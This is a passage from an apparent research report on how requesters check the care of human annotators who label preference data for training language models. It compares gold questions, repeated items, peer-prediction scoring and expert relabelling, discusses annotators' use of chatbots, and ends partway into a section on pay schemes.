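In the most familiar check, an expert labels a random sample of the annotator's finished items, and the requester counts the matches. This comparison relies on the two judging independently, so the expert shouldn't see the annotator's labels first.

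How informative this is depends on how clear-cut the items are. If careful annotators prefer the first answer with probability p and the expert prefers it with probability q, then for that item

c = 4·(p − ½)·(q − ½).

When both probabilities are 0.85, c is 0.49. When both are 0.6, c is only 0.04, and comparing a label with the expert's opinion gives almost no information about whether the annotator was paying attention. If careful annotators tend to choose one label and the expert tends to choose the other, c is negative, and annotators who take more care will match the expert less often.

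The annotator submitted these items without knowing which ones the expert would pick, so they could not recognise the checked items or prepare for them. The drawback is that the expert has to read both answers and form a judgement, which is roughly as much work as labelling the item again. Liu and colleagues point out that a company with enough money for this could have the experts label the data in the first place, though it would then need a way to check the experts.

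### Planting gold questions

The requester can mix gold questions, which are items with known answers, into the ordinary work and count how many each annotator gets right. The requester pays for the expert's judgement once and can reuse it for every annotator. Because the answer key does not vary, q is 1 and the formula reduces to c = 2p − 1. If careful annotators answer 95% of the gold questions correctly, c is 0.9.

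The requester pays annotators to label gold questions but learns nothing new about the items themselves. If one item in ten is a gold question, the requester pays for ten labels and gets nine it can use. It also has to build a stock of gold questions and replace those that annotators have learned to recognize.

The method assumes that the answer key is right and that annotators treat gold questions like any other item. An annotator who can spot the gold questions can be careful on those alone and still appear to have an η close to 1.

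### Showing the same item twice

Liu and colleagues propose repeating some items later in an annotator's queue and counting how often the two labels match. This check needs neither an expert nor an agreed answer, so an annotator with unusual tastes can pass as easily as anyone else. Each check requires one additional label from the annotator, which is usually much cheaper than an expert's.

Even careful annotators sometimes contradict themselves. Liu and colleagues set the probability of this at δ/2, which makes c equal to 1 − δ for the repeat check. The repeat check is therefore more informative than comparison with an expert whenever 1 − δ is larger than the expert's c. For example, if careful annotators repeat their earlier choice 95% of the time, δ is 0.1 and c is 0.9, so the repeat check is more informative than an expert whose c is 0.5.

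This advantage depends on δ being small, which Liu and colleagues assume rather than measure. Their main simulation of contracts sets δ at 0.02, so that careful annotators contradict themselves only 1% of the time. That would be reasonable if a 60-40 split between annotators came from people with firm but different tastes. But it could also arise because each person finds the two answers about equally good and might choose differently next week. In that case, c for a repeat would be 4·(p − ½)², the same as for an expert with the same leanings as the annotators, and the repeat check would have no statistical advantage. Splits probably have both causes, and a requester could estimate how much each contributes by giving trusted people the same items a few weeks apart.

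Repeating an item too soon can also distort the result, because an annotator who guessed at random may remember the guess and give it again. The formula also assumes that an annotator who was careful with an item the first time will be careful the second time. If attention instead varies independently between the two passes, the annotator is careful both times on only η² of the items, so an annotator with η = 0.9 will look like one with η = 0.81.

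### Scoring annotators against one another

Requesters often already collect several labels for each item, so they could compare each annotator's labels with the others. But rewarding agreement alone would also reward annotators who take the same shortcut. Peer prediction is a family of scoring rules designed to reward honest, careful answers more highly.

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005. Their rule uses one person's report to forecast another person's, and rewards the first person according to how accurate the forecast is. If everyone else is honest, nobody gains by lying. But to make the forecasts, the requester must know in advance how one person's opinion relates to another's.

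Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh removed that requirement in 2013 for tasks with two possible answers. Under their rule, an annotator gains a point for matching a peer on an item both have labelled. The annotator loses a point if their label on a second item, which the peer didn't label, matches the peer's label on a third item, which the annotator didn't label. Two people who always choose the first answer will match both times and score 1 − 1 = 0. Two people who flip coins will also average 0, because they match half the time in each comparison.

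Two careful annotators do better, with an average score of about 0.25 if each picks the more popular answer 85% of the time and that answer is equally likely to appear first or second. They then match on 74.5% of shared items and 50% of unrelated ones. If they are careful on only some items, the average falls to c·η·η′/2, where η′ is the peer's level of care. An annotator whose peer flips coins therefore averages 0 however hard they work. A peer is equivalent to an expert with informativeness c·η′ instead of c.

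These rules also have more than one stable outcome. *Deep Bayesian Trust* (2018) notes that under earlier peer-based schemes, workers who solve the items and then relabel their answers in a consistent way can earn as much as honest workers. In a comparison task, everyone would work out which answer is better and then report the other one. Annotators seem to have little reason to coordinate on that, and a few gold questions would expose it, so a more realistic danger is that they coordinate on a shortcut.

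*Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, 2025) adapts the approach to pairwise comparisons for language models. It treats effort and truthfulness as separate choices by the annotator, and defines three incentive properties that a good scheme should have. But Manyika and colleagues only "hope to prove" that their proposal, Acyclic Peer Agreement, can satisfy all three, so requesters cannot yet rely on it.

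*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that peer prediction, where it works, reduces the need for experts. The paper also warns that schemes which reward effort may disadvantage contributors with little time, few resources or little familiarity with the task.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose a requester wants to tell an annotator with η = 0.9 from one with η = 0.8, and accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction. If P₁ and P₂ are the pass rates of the two annotators, the number of checks is approximately

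n = [1.645 · (√(P₁(1 − P₁)) + √(P₂(1 − P₂))) / (P₁ − P₂)]²,

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal distribution. The table also shows what happens when the two annotators are further apart.

| η of the two annotators | c | Pass rates | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 72.5% and 70% | about 3,500 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.9 | 90.5% and 86% | about 550 |
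| 0.9 and 0.8 | 1 | 95% and 90% | about 290 |
| 1 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 75% and 70% | about 860 |
| 1 and 0.8 | 0.9 | 95% and 86% | about 110 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 72.5% and 55% | about 80 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.9 | 90.5% and 59% | about 20 |

An expert who takes three minutes per item would need about 175 hours to check 3,500 items. If the annotator labels 1,000 items a week, those items represent three and a half weeks of output, and the annotator's level of care may change in that time. The more informative check needs about 550 items, or a little over half a week's output.

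Raising c from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the number of checks needed to less than a sixth, although c less than doubles. Liu and colleagues express this with Fisher information, a statistical measure that equals c²/(1 − c²η²) for one check. At η = 0.9, it rises from 0.31 to 2.36. A requester with a fixed budget may therefore do better to improve the comparison, for instance by dropping items on which careful people are evenly split, than to add more checks of the same kind.

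Catching an annotator who barely reads the items takes only 20 to 80 checks, but telling a careful annotator from a slightly less careful one takes hundreds or thousands. I suspect most routine checking catches only annotators who barely read the items. That is useful, but an annotator could still put less effort into one item in five without anyone noticing.

Liu and colleagues calculate a lower figure for their own version of the problem. On three of four preference datasets, an expert would have to inspect roughly 100 to 500 items per annotator to bring the sum of the two error rates down to a reasonable level. Far fewer would be enough on the fourth, Skywork, because one answer is clearly better in most of its pairs. Liu and colleagues consider it infeasible to inspect even a few hundred labels a week for an annotator who produces 1,000.

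Their targets are easier than those in the example. The good annotator in their main calculation is careful on every item (η = 1), which widens the gap between the two pass rates. When they lower η to 0.98 or 0.96, the error rates rise. Their figure is also a lower bound, so a real test may need more items but never fewer. It assumes the expert knows the exact probability that people would prefer each answer, whereas a real expert has only an opinion. They estimate these probabilities from reward models or existing scores. The 3,500 checks in the example come from an ordinary count of matches, so the two figures don't conflict.

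A requester that only wants to know whether a batch is good enough can spread its checks across annotators. With c = 0.9, about 550 checks can distinguish an average η of 0.9 from an average of 0.8, whether the requester checks one person's work 550 times or checks 11 labels from each of 50 people. With only 11 checks per person, the requester can accept or reject the batch but can't tell who was responsible for the result.

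### The golden-question experiment on Prolific

Gold questions need clear answers, so they have to be items on which careful people agree. To find such items, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, use a reward model to estimate, for each pair of answers, the probability that people would prefer the first. They select the pairs for which this probability is furthest from 50%. In the tenth of pairs furthest from 50%, the model's predictions matched the existing labels more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they tested. They suggest having human experts then filter the selection.

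They then recruited 90 annotators through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and asked them to choose the safer of two responses to a prompt. Each annotator answered seven ordinary questions and two gold ones. For 45 of them, the gold questions used pairs that the reward model had selected, and they looked like the ordinary questions. The other 45 saw the same two pairs, each labelled as an attention check, with an instruction to select a particular response.

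Everyone received a fixed payment, plus a bonus of half that amount if they answered both gold questions correctly. In the task description, annotators were told in advance about the bonus and that the attention check would look similar to the other questions.

| Type of gold question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
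| Instructed attention check | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The accuracy figures cover only the seven ordinary questions. Annotators who passed either kind of gold question did better on these than those who failed, so both kinds helped identify the more accurate annotators. The ordinary-looking gold questions were somewhat better at this.

Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that the larger gap reflects a stronger influence on annotators' behaviour, but the experiment can't show this. Both groups had the same bonus, and there was no third group without one. Each gap is also a comparison within one group, so it might not have changed if the bonus had made everyone more careful by the same amount.

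Skill could also explain part of the difference. Someone with poor judgement about safety is likely to fail both the ordinary questions and the gold questions that resemble them. An instruction to select the second response tests attention but not judgement about safety, so the result should predict accuracy less well than gold questions do, even if it measures attention perfectly.

The 4.1-point difference between the two gaps is also not large for an experiment of this size. With 45 people in each group and seven ordinary questions per person, its standard error is about 5 points even if similar numbers of people passed and failed. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people who fail gold questions label less accurately, but weak evidence that one kind of gold question is better than the other.

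*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* provides somewhat better evidence that testing can change behaviour. It compares ways of using visible gold questions, which give workers feedback on how they did, in tasks such as marking every object in an image. Testing workers both at the start and regularly afterwards sustained quality better than doing only one of these, and adding consequences such as warnings and bonuses improved it further. This further improvement is hard to attribute to sorting alone, but feedback also teaches workers what the requester wants, so the results don't isolate the effect of effort.

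### Passing checks without being careful

Careless annotators are easiest to catch when they label at random. One who always chooses the longer answer gives the same label each time an item is repeated, and so passes 100% of repeat checks. A careful annotator with δ = 0.1 passes only 95%, so ranking annotators by repeat checks would put the careless one first.

The requester can catch some rules by swapping the order of the two answers when it repeats an item. An annotator who always chooses the first answer will contradict themselves every time. Swapping does not catch a preference for length, because the same answer is longer in either order.

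Peer scoring is even worse at catching this shortcut. If everybody chooses the longer answer, any two annotators match on every shared item. On unrelated items, the longer answer is as likely to come first as second, so they match half the time. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule they average 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, twice the score of the two careful annotators in the earlier example. The rule protects against annotators who ignore the items, but it fails when they all rely on the same superficial feature.

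Comparing labels with an expert's offers partial protection. If the expert prefers the longer answer 65% of the time, an annotator who always chooses it will pass 65% of checks. With c = 0.5, the requester would estimate η at 0.6, which is low enough to attract attention but still too high, because the annotator has judged no items carefully. A better test would use gold questions in which the shorter answer is clearly right, since an annotator who relies on length would fail all of them.

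One weakness of gold questions is that workers can share them. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters Is Gold*, built a browser plug-in and a server that let crowd workers pool information and detect which questions were gold. They tested the system on data from a popular platform and found that it could still work against various methods of randomising gold questions or generating them automatically.

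In a later experiment, Checco, Bates and Demartini found in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that workers who used the system spent more time on the questions it flagged but did not neglect the others, so the overall quality of their work rose. This may not hold outside the experiment, because workers who seek out such a tool to save time may behave differently from those who are given one. Even if quality doesn't fall, the requester will overestimate it, because workers give the gold questions more attention than the rest.

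Easy gold questions are a problem even when nobody recognises them. Liu, Cai and colleagues want gold questions to have certain answers and to resemble the ordinary items. But many ordinary items are close calls, so selecting the most certain pairs makes the test unrepresentative. Suppose a careful annotator gets 99% of easy items and 80% of hard ones right, while an annotator who skims gets 98% and 60%. By the same formula as before, telling them apart would take about 1,550 easy gold questions but only about 55 hard ones. The high c of easy questions is misleading here because it measures how well they separate careful annotators from coin flippers, not from skimmers.

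Hard gold questions take more work to prepare because somebody has to establish the correct answers. An expert may be able to do this for a subtle error in a proof or a program by demonstrating that one answer is wrong, but there may be no correct choice between two equally accurate answers that differ in tone.

### When annotators can copy from an AI

Access to a good AI model gives annotators a particularly effective shortcut. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) analyses annotators who are given an AI's suggested answer and decide how much effort to put into checking it. If the AI is wrong with probability p and the annotator catches a share k of its errors, the final answer is right with probability 1 − p·(1 − k).

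If an AI's labels are wrong 2% of the time, an annotator who never checks them is still right 98% of the time. One who catches 80% of the errors is right 99.6% of the time, and one who catches 90% is right 99.8% of the time. A requester would need about 7,900 ordinary gold questions to tell the second from the third with a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other.

Yin and colleagues prove that this undermines any payment rule based only on observed accuracy, including rules that use gold questions, spot checks or agreement between annotators. As the AI's error rate approaches zero, the payment needed to keep people checking grows without limit.

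Their remedy is to plant items, called sentinels, on which the AI's suggestion is deliberately wrong. The annotator can only get these right by noticing the error, so the test no longer depends on how often the AI makes mistakes on its own. Telling the same two annotators apart would take about 130 sentinels, a sixtieth of the number of ordinary gold questions needed.

The requester can make sentinels by altering the AI's answer or by reusing real mistakes that earlier annotators corrected. Real mistakes are harder to recognise as planted, but their supply is limited and shrinks as models improve. Yin and colleagues tested their method on existing survey and protein data with simulated annotators, so they haven't shown how people respond to it. For example, if sentinels are much more common than natural errors, annotators may learn to look for the kind of mistake the requester tends to plant.

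Sentinels also work best when the requester supplies the AI. If annotators paste the items into their own chatbot, the requester can't change what it suggests. Yin and colleagues propose choosing items that the AI is known to get wrong, but acknowledge that this may make the sample less typical. Repeat and peer checks would not help much here, since a chatbot may well give the same answer to one annotator twice, or to several annotators.

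### Which checks work at a distance

Expert relabelling begins only after the labels have arrived, so a requester can use it under any contract to check the work of employees, freelancers or a vendor's staff without their cooperation. To assess individual annotators, though, the requester needs to know who produced each label, and a vendor may deliver a batch without that information.

Gold questions also work through a vendor, as long as the requester writes them and keeps the answers secret. A vendor that knows which items are gold could give them to its best annotators, and would have a financial reason to do so if its fee depended on the score. More people can share the answers in a large, anonymous pool, so a requester using a crowd has to replace its gold questions more often than one using a small team.

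A repeat check requires the same person to label an item again after enough time to forget it. This is easy to arrange with an employee or a long-term contractor, but almost impossible with a crowd worker who labels forty items in an afternoon. A vendor could accidentally invalidate the check by sending the second copy to somebody else.

Peer scoring needs several people to label the same items independently. A crowd provides many peers, most of whom have never met. Colleagues in one office can easily agree on a shared rule, perhaps without thinking of it as cheating. When specialists are scarce, there may be nobody to compare an annotator with.

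A short relationship limits all four checks more than a distant contract does. Even at c = 0.9, it takes about ten gold questions to tell a careful annotator (η = 0.9) from someone who flips a coin on every item. If an annotator labels only forty items, those ten questions are a quarter of the work, and the 550 checks needed to tell η = 0.9 from η = 0.8 are impossible.

Longer relationships give annotators more chances to manipulate the requester. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) notes that if a requester learns from past work how much it has to pay for effort, returning workers have a reason to make it think effort requires a higher reward. But a requester can measure an individual's care closely only if that person stays long enough to produce a few hundred checkable labels. If the pool turns over every few days, the requester can screen out the worst workers and judge the average quality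 of each batch, but it will know little about how careful each remaining annotator is.

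## Telling low effort from low skill, unclear instructions and honest disagreement

An annotator who fails many checks may be careless, but low skill, unclear instructions and honest disagreement are also common causes of a low agreement rate. A requester that assumes carelessness might offer a bonus for matching the reviewer's labels, which helps only when carelessness is the cause.

| Cause | Remedy | Likely effect of a bonus for agreement |
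|---|---|---|
| Low effort | Better incentives | The annotator may take more care |
| Low skill | Training, easier items or different annotators | The annotator tries harder and still gets it wrong |
| Unclear instructions | Rewriting them | Annotators guess what the reviewer meant |
| Honest disagreement | Keeping the different labels | Annotators report the reviewer's opinion instead of their own |

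Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. The paper uses a similar list, but counts any failure to follow instructions as an "error", which groups low effort with low skill. It also adds a category for items that don't contain enough information for anyone to label. The interviewees mostly thought of errors as honest mistakes, caused by fatigue or by shortcuts such as judging a text's mood from a few keywords.

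Harvey and colleagues cite an earlier study in which managers treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. When that many people disagree, the cause is more likely to be the instructions or the items, and replacing the annotators won't fix either.

### How much disagreement comes from low effort

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two public datasets in which several people had compared each pair of answers. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second. The researchers read a sample of the disputed pairs and noted what might have divided people. They cited answer length in 38% of the sampled pairs from the first dataset and 44% from the second, and a vague prompt in 20% and 22%. They cited mistakes in the answers, which one annotator might notice and another miss,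 in 14% and 24%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste. But they inferred the causes from the answers and could not see how the annotators worked. If one annotator always picks the longer answer to save time, and another reads both and prefers the shorter one, the result looks like a difference in taste.

OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project provides better evidence, because its researchers did some of the labelling themselves. Working alone, they agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same model, and about 80% of the easiest, which were between a model's summary and a human-written one. Agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons.

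These researchers had designed the task and needed good labels, so they had good reason to be careful. If they disagreed on a fifth to a third of comparisons, a contractor with 70% agreement isn't necessarily shirking. Most of their differences probably came from something a colleague could point out, such as a missed detail or another reading of the criteria, since agreement rose to 95%. But some researchers may have given way without being persuaded, so real disagreement probably remained on more than 5% of comparisons.

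Leaving out the workers with poorer agreement rates did not improve OpenAI's reward model, which suggests that their labels were not simply random. Labels that workers gave with low confidence were also better to keep than to drop. But OpenAI had already dismissed its weakest workers, so filtering might still help with a crowd in which many people submit spam.

The project's figures on majority votes also suggest that the items mattered more than the workers. Taking the most common label from three contractors raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If each contractor had departed from the researchers' choices independently, the majority would have matched them

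0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 = 81%

of the time. This would be true even if some contractors were much more careless than others, as long as items went to contractors at random. The lower figure suggests that departures clustered on particular items, as they would if some comparisons were close calls. A shortcut that many contractors shared could have the same effect.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found one pair of summaries in OpenAI's data that split the labellers 11 to 11 and another for which all 22 votes went to the same summary. They trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each. The model trained on the items with the lowest agreement learned most slowly, but the most accurate model was trained on items with a mixture of agreement levels, rather than only those with the highest agreement. A requester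 who discards every disputed item may therefore lose useful training data.

Low effort can still be a serious problem in some pools. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people and models could tell if "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers discarded the work of 23 of 41 crowd workers and complained of inattentiveness. Discarding this work raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33.

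In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers disagreed more on ambiguous texts, as careful people would. But their agreement with the original human labels was low even on tasks where other people's labels were reliable. Ambiguity can't explain the low agreement on those tasks, so it must come from the workers' effort, skill or understanding of the task.

### A diagnostic procedure

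A requester can separate the four causes with five steps, starting with those that take the least time from reviewers.

Giving annotators some items twice can help separate low effort from unclear instructions and honest disagreement. Annotators who guess will often contradict themselves, while those who misread a rule or hold an unusual opinion will usually repeat their earlier label, even though it differs from other people's. Low-skilled annotators tend to fall in between because they are consistent on items they understand and guess on the rest.

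Annotators who honestly disagree should match their own earlier scores more closely than they match each other's. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) gives an example. Six annotators rescored some of the same images after five months, and their new scores had a correlation of 0.79 with their own earlier scores, compared with 0.67 between different annotators.

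But annotators can be inconsistent without being careless. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe an annotator who rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They argue that a routine greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about. Another annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one day and evasive the next.

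Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't be the whole explanation for inconsistency, because people who pass attention checks are inconsistent too. But someone can pass a few attention checks and still rush through greetings. Requesters will learn more from repeating items with a substantial difference to judge.

Few teams check whether annotators agree with themselves when they label the same item again. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, only 56 of which reported such a check. One of their interviewees said of the idea, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

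**2. Easy gold questions** should need attention but no special knowledge, and they shouldn't depend on a rule that people might read in different ways. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, chose four test questions from items on which annotators in an earlier round had almost completely agreed. Annotators with low skill, the wrong reading of a rule or an unusual opinion should pass such questions, while those who guess will fail some. Skimmers may also pass, so a good score doesn't rule out low effort.

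**3. Time per item can help identify low effort.** A short time is suspicious if nobody could have read the text that quickly. The pattern across items is often more useful than the average, because careful annotators slow down for long answers and close calls, while someone who isn't reading may spend about the same time on every item. Experts can also be fast, so time alone isn't enough evidence.

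**4. Requesters can ask for written reasons on a small sample.** Careless annotators tend to give reasons that would fit any pair, such as "more detailed". Unskilled annotators may give specific reasons that are wrong. An annotator who has misread the instructions gives a sensible reason based on the wrong criterion. Repeat items can't reveal this misreading. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive.

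Having to give reasons may also make people read more carefully. If an annotator's accuracy jumps on the items that require a reason, the problem was probably effort, because writing a reason doesn't give them subject knowledge they lacked.

**5. Discussing the disputed items.** The requester should collect annotators' reasons before the discussion, so that they can't adjust them to suit the reviewer. Careless annotators can usually see their mistake when they reread the item, while unskilled ones need someone to explain the subject. If the instructions were unclear, annotators agree once the requester decides what the rule means. If they accept the same facts and rule but still choose different labels, the disagreement is honest. Harvey and colleagues also suggest letting annotators mark an item as impossible to label, which separates unclear instructions from missing information.

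Distance makes the last step, discussion, especially hard because the requester needs a way to talk to the person who produced the label. A requester that receives anonymous batches from a vendor may find that annotators are consistent and attentive but still not know whether they misunderstood a rule or disagreed with it.

### A worked example

Anna, Ben and Chloe, who all chose the faulty program in the first example of this report, now have a colleague called Dan. Each of the four agrees with the requester's reviewer on 65% of comparisons between short programs. The figures in this table are invented.

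| | Anna | Ben | Chloe | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with reviewer | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Same label on repeated items | 60% | 78% | 94% | 93% |
| Easy gold questions right | 72% | 96% | 95% | 97% |
| Typical time per item | 20 seconds | 150 seconds | 140 seconds | 145 seconds |
| Written reason | "Looks more complete" | Says a correct loop stops too early | "Easier for a beginner to read" | "Both work, and clear code matters more than speed" |
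| After discussion | Sees the fault on rereading | Needs someone to explain the loop | Changes her choice once she learns that correctness comes first | Accepts the facts and keeps his choice |

Anna scores low on both repeats and gold questions and works much faster than the others, so she needs better incentives or closer supervision. Ben is careful but contradicts himself when the code is too hard for him, so he needs training or simpler programs. The gap between his 78% on repeats and Dan's 93% is hard to establish, because the sample-size formula for checks gives about 54 repeated items to tell the two rates apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction.

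Chloe and Dan have almost the same numbers. Only their reasons and the discussion show that Chloe needs clearer instructions and that Dan understands the task but disagrees with the reviewer.

Annotators will often fit more than one column. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that causes of disagreement interact. For instance, ambiguous language can lead different groups to read the same text in systematically different ways. A requester may have to fix the instructions and rerun the checks before it can tell how much of the remaining disagreement is honest.

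### What the requester asked for

Whether Dan's labels are a problem depends on why the requester hired him. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. As an extension of the designers, they apply the designers' judgement to items the designers have no time to label. As a source of evidence, they inform the designers about the facts or about what a community thinks. As an authority, they have some right to decide how the model should behave because they represent the public.

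If Dan is there as an extension of designers who value speed, his labels are wrong, however much thought he gave them. If he is there as evidence of what programmers like, his labels are what the requester paid for, and correcting them would spoil the data. If he is there as evidence about a fact, such as which program runs faster, his label could be right even if the reviewer disagrees. If he is there as an authority, he is entitled to his choice even if the designers dislike it.

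Coyne therefore recommends checking annotators against gold labels written by the designers only when the annotators act as an extension of the designers. Agreement between annotators is a reasonable check in that role, or when they are judging facts, but not when they are reporting preferences or exercising authority. Someone who doesn't read the items is careless in any of these roles, so repeated items and reading times remain useful checks.

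Coyne finds the difference in published projects. OpenAI's researchers said that InstructGPT was meant to follow their own preferences, and they favoured applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. In a 2022 project to train a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic mostly let crowd workers decide what those words meant and did not filter workers by agreement. Someone with Dan's 65% agreement rate could have failed OpenAI's screening and kept working for Anthropic.

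Instructions often don't make clear whose standards annotators should apply. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but an annotator could wonder whether to judge this by company policy, community standards or their own view. Coyne calls the resulting mixture of labels "fragmentation" and suggests that it may partly explain low agreement in the field. Nobody seems to have tested this, but requesters can easily name the standard in the question. "Which answer best fits company policy?" and "Which answer would most people find offensive?" leave much less room for doubt.

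Filtering annotators can also change the opinions in a dataset. In one set of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the difference may be arithmetic, since people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to contradict themselves. Either way, a requester that wants to know what the public considers harmful could alter the answer while trying to remove careless work.

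### When annotators use language models

Pasting items into a chatbot saves effort, as skimming does, but is harder to diagnose because the chatbot will probably answer easy gold questions correctly and can give specific, fluent reasons when asked.

An early estimate suggested that crowd workers commonly used language models to do their tasks. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words. They trained a classifier on human-written summaries from an earlier study and on summaries by ChatGPT, and estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the new summaries. The sample was only 46 summaries, and the 95% confidence intervals ran from 20% to 61%. The task was also unusually tempting to hand to a chatbot, which could easily do work that a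 person would find laborious.

The latest direct measurement is much lower. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the chat histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them to 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions, with no detectable increase over time. Although 68% of the workers had used it for at least one submission, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

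The two estimates are compatible because the later one is an average over more than 127,000 studies, and in many of them assistance may have saved little effort. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid tasks, so the rate might be well above 1% for a job comparing long technical answers. The 1% also excludes other chatbots, which 76.5% of these workers used more than once a month. On the other hand, weekly ChatGPT users may use it more for their work than the average Prolific worker does.

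Detecting such help is difficult. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for suspicious copying and pasting and flagged 8% of participants in a five-minute Prolific survey. This method can wrongly flag people who paste their own writing and miss those who use a browser extension. Detectors that analyse prose don't work on preference labels, because a choice between two answers contains no prose. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, which Prolific's detector doesn't screen.

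Requesters mostly rely on their own impressions. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowds. Of those 100, 44 had noticed language-model use, most often from the writing style or unusually fast completion. About 39% of the 44 had rejected submissions because of it, and the same share had blocked workers. A fluent writer can be mistaken for a chatbot, so some honest workers have probably lost pay this way.

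Requesters on Prolific rarely rejected any work, and they approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions. These included all 60 for which Sehgal and colleagues could see a payment decision and confirm that the instructions prohibited AI. The researchers recommend looking at a worker's record across many studies, since a few people produce most of the AI-assisted work. A requester with long-term annotators can build such a record itself, while one that hires a new crowd for each batch depends on the platform for it.

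Using a chatbot lowers quality when the chatbot replaces the judgement the requester is paying for. If the requester wants people's own preferences, a chatbot's choice is worthless even when it is sensible, because the requester could have asked the chatbot directly. On Prolific, 55% of AI-assisted submissions included AI-written content for questions about attitudes, preferences, evaluations or other personal matters.

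*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), which studied people labelling video with AI suggestions, warns that higher agreement may mean fewer arbitrary differences or the loss of meaningful ones, so agreement rates can hide that loss.

Using a chatbot does little harm when the annotator still makes the judgement. For example, someone labelling in a second language might choose an answer themselves and use a chatbot to correct the grammar of their written explanation. For factual items, a chatbot can improve the label. An annotator who asks one for a drug's maximum dose and then checks the answer against a reliable source may do better than one who relies on memory, but copying the dose unchecked would add any chatbot errors to the data.

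About half of the researchers who answered Velutharambath and colleagues' question on acceptable use would allow some help from language models, most often with grammar. Researchers who allow it can ask annotators to disclose it. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed language-model use, nine said workers had volunteered this information. Annotators are unlikely to disclose their use if they expect to lose pay for it.

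## Setting pay: hourly wages, piece rates, bonuses and the prospect of more work

Of the four annotators in the worked example, only Anna, who skims, is likely to label better under a different pay scheme. A requester can choose from four basic forms of pay, and many schemes combine them.

| Form of pay | How the annotator earns more | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | Working more hours | Slow work, since a careless hour pays as much as a careful one |
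| Piece rate | Finishing more items | Haste |
| Threshold bonus | Passing a set share of checks | Just enough care to pass |
| Pay proportional to measured quality | Passing more checks | Pay that depends partly on luck |

Piece rates can pay hasty annotators far more per hour than careful ones. At 80 cents a comparison, Anna earns $144 an hour by spending 20 seconds on each one, while a colleague who spends 150 seconds earns $19.20. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of ways to measure agreement between annotators, notes that flat pay per item leaves slow or careful people with very low hourly earnings. It recommends basing pay on observed completion times and paying more for complex items. The requester should measure those times with people it knows to be careful, because rates based on skimmers' times would require a pace that careful people couldn't match.

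Piece rates are riskier when quality is hard to check. In *Complex tasks and motivating crowdworkers*, Adena and Harke (2021) planned an experiment on other ways to motivate people who rate articles, partly because piece rates may make such work faster but worse.

An hourly wage removes the direct reward for haste, but time limits can bring it back. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 US data workers by the union and the advocacy group TechEquity. Among those given an average estimated time for each task, more than half felt that it was often too short for accurate work. If a vendor pays only for the estimated time, workers earn a fixed amount per task, as they would under a piece rate.

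*CRACKS* (2024), a dataset of geological faults that crowd workers marked in images, combined several forms of pay. Its creators aimed for at least $15 an hour and paid 12 cents per image. The rate rose over the last 160 of the 400 images, which gave workers a reason to finish. Workers also received $1 for each batch in which their consistency score exceeded a threshold. Those who finished earned between $71.20 and $91.20, so the consistency bonus was at most 22% of their pay.

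### Threshold bonuses compared with linear pay

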